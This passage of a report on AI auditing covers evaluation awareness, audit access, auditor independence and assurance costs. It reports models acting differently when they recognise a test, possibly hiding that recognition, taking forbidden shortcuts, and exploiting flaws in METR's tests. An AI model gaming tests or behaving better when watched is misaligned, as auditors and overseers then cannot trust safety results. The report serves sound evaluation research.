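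A pass is better evidence of natural robustness than of adversarial robustness. Differences between patients or scanners are not chosen to exploit a model's weak points, so X-ray software that does well on a fair sample of a hospital's images will probably do well on next month's images too. This inference allows for sampling error, but it fails if the hospital makes a change that the sample does not reflect.

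### Models that recognise the test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured whether language models can tell tests from real use. The researchers gave 12 models a set of 746 records, some from tests and some from real conversations or coding sessions, and asked which came from tests. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 would be guessing. Within each commercial family, the newest model did best. Because the models were asked directly, the result does not show that they think about testing unprompted.

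System cards from 2026 contain evidence that AI models can recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, looked for remarks about testing in the written reasoning of OpenAI's models. Anthropic also examines its models' internal calculations, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects some of the earlier results, and the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's latest ones.

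| Model | What the evaluators counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Remarks about being in a test, at the "xhigh" reasoning setting | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same, at the same setting | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same, at the maximum setting | 50.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Remarks about being in a test, in one alignment evaluation | About 9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Internal signs that recognising a test shaped a choice | 36% |
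| Claude Mythos 5.2 | The same | 43% |

The OpenAI and Anthropic figures are not comparable because they come from different tests and count different things. A low count of remarks about being tested is also hard to interpret. According to Forkast, Apollo found such remarks in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo cautioned that the newer model might recognise fewer tests or might only show its recognition less. Internal measurements make the second explanation plausible. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite Anthropic research that found signs of recognition in about 26% of the problems in a programming benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations.

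Recognition damages a test result only if it changes behaviour. Vishwarupe and colleagues define the difference as

$$D = P_{\text{test}} - P_{\text{use}}$$

where $P$ is the rate of some behaviour in test-like conditions and in conditions like real use. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the safety claim allows at most 10% in real use. If the model holds back during tests, so that $D$ is −20 percentage points, the real rate is 25% and the claim is false.

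An auditor cannot find $D$ by averaging more test runs. Over an equal mix of test-like and ordinary settings, a model that always behaves well in the test-like ones and badly in the ordinary ones has the same average as a model that behaves well half the time in both. The auditor has to run the same task in both settings and compare the results.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. When the experimenter added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experimenter used one artificial environment and calls the work tentative, but an auditor who saw only the 7% would have underestimated the cheating by a factor of about five.

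Other studies found smaller effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites other work in which the size and direction of the effect varied between models. It would therefore be wrong to discard every test that a model recognises, but an auditor cannot assume the effect is small for the model being audited. In their post, cheema complains that Anthropic's system card gives little or no estimate of the effect for Mythos 5.2, so readers do not know how much to adjust its results.

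OpenAI tried to address the problem by replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also mentioned testing more often. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed awareness of testing, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is useful evidence that Astra's better record is not due only to recognising tests, but the models may have recognised some tests without mentioning it.

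Evaluators have sometimes said that a good result means little. Apollo had only three days to test Astra and saw signs that the model recognised it was being tested, so it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of another model because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

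A bad result can be ambiguous too. In AISI's hacking test, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted errors in the simulation. If it attacks only targets that it correctly believes to be fake, its attacks would be much weaker evidence of what it would do on the real internet. AISI is running further experiments to find out whether that is the case.

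This problem affects the EU's duties for general-purpose models, the audits Illinois will require, and hiring tools built on language models. X-ray software is unlikely to have it, since an image classifier receives only an image.

### What the auditor gets to see

An auditor with "black-box" access can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this is not enough. An auditor who has the model's parameters can run stronger attacks, look for internal signs that the model recognises the test, and retrain a copy to see whether it can do something it normally refuses to do.

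*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box access as a minimum. An auditor can query any type of model as often as needed, and this is less risky than handing over the parameters. The paper also claims that the answers are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That is reasonable for a credit model that receives the same columns of numbers in a test as in use, but the experiment with Fable 5.2 shows why it no longer holds for every language model.

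Companies have good reasons to limit access, since a leaked model could harm its developer and thieves could remove its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay confidential, but suggest ways to let auditors use them. A few members of the audit team could read sensitive documents on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Software could also analyse material that is too sensitive for the auditor to read, but this works only if the auditor can check the software. Otherwise, the company could choose what the software leaves out.

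OpenAI gave METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, access to GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning and to a version without the usual safeguards, according to METR (2026). METR still could not firmly measure the model's ability on long software tasks, because the score depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model exploited flaws in the tests. The model did this more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. Deeper access helps an auditor notice cheating, but it does not fix a test that allows it.

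### Who pays the auditor, and who checks the auditor?

Developers usually pay for outside audits and can choose a less demanding firm. Financial auditing has the same conflict of interest, since companies pay the accountants who check their books. But accountants work under detailed standards, and in the United States a separate body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects and can discipline the firms that audit listed companies.

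Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI that could withdraw a firm's accreditation. They also propose waiting periods before people move between AI companies and audit firms, standard contract terms, and limits on how much an auditor depends on one client. For the most demanding audits, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. The White House Accord contains no such rules.

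Developers can influence evaluators through approval rights as well as payment. METR discloses that it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its published summary. METR did publish the unflattering result about cheating, and the approval requirement does not show that OpenAI changed the findings. But readers cannot tell what METR would have written without it. The Illinois act will not completely remove this doubt, because the public will see only a redacted copy of each report.

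Standards for bodies that certify AI management are more developed than standards for bodies that certify AI models. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, applies to bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. It supplements the general international rules for certifiers of management systems with requirements specific to AI, including requirements for auditors' competence. A certifier that meets it is better qualified to judge whether a company has proper procedures for robustness testing, but the certificate does not show that a particular model withstood an attack.

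Few people have both the technical and the auditing skills that the work needs. Desai describes one attempt to combine them, a joint service from the main US accountants' association and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. The service pairs a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents.

### What stronger assurance would cost

The four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 let an auditor state how much a pass is worth. They differ in time, access and how far the auditor relies on the company's word:

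| Level | Typical length | What an audit can find | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Careless practice, selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
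| 3, high | Several years | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

By this scale, Apollo's three days with Astra were short even for the lowest level. They were also far fewer than the 20 business days the EU Code of Practice gives as an example, although Apollo was only one of several outside testers.

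Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. The estimates assume an audit of a frontier developer, so they are little help in estimating the cost for a small company that sells hiring software. They also cover only the audit, so a developer would have to budget separately for its own tests and for fixing what the auditor finds.

The largest developers can afford these sums. California's and Illinois's main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a $600,000 audit would cost them less than 0.12% of that revenue. The cost is harder on small providers because they have fewer sales to spread it over. Desai warns that if assurance is too expensive, smaller firms will go without it.

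Stronger claims also cost more to verify. Pieces Technologies, for example, would have needed about 300,000 checked summaries to support its claim of fewer than one severe error in 100,000. At three minutes each, checking them would take one clinician 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work. A claim of one error in 1,000 would need only about 3,000 summaries and 150 hours. Buyers therefore pay partly for a lower promised error rate, and for many products a weaker claim with good evidence would be more useful.

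### What audits achieve without proving safety

Defenders of audits reply that an audit can be worthwhile without proving a system safe. It can force a company to document its work, give courts and regulators something to hold the company to, and expose weak systems before release.

The evidence on documentation is mixed. Astra's system card discloses results that reflect badly on the model, including AISI's, and OpenAI later corrected some of its health scores after finding a faulty test set-up. But Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the card gave "barely any details" about one test of factual errors and left out the number of questions. Without that number, outsiders can't calculate the margin of error. Publication alone also doesn't ensure careful audits. State auditors found many problems in reports published under New York City's hiring law that city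 officials had missed.

The argument about liability has some support. The FTC acted against IntelliVision and Workado because they lacked evidence for their claims, and its orders now require them to have that evidence. But those cases settled, and no court has yet decided whether a frontier developer's tests were careful enough. Liability can also make audits less informative if lawyers keep the worst findings privileged.

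The best-supported claim is that audits expose weaknesses. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that rarely refused requests for help in evading safety screening when the separate biological filters were switched off. SecureBio reported this on 30 October. By 6 November OpenAI had supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

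Versions with the full safeguards had refused the requests all along, so the flaw was in an inner layer of protection that would matter if the filters failed. The perfect score after the repair is weaker evidence than the original failure, because OpenAI knew by then what SecureBio was testing. Requests on the same subject that OpenAI had not seen would show whether the repair works beyond that test.
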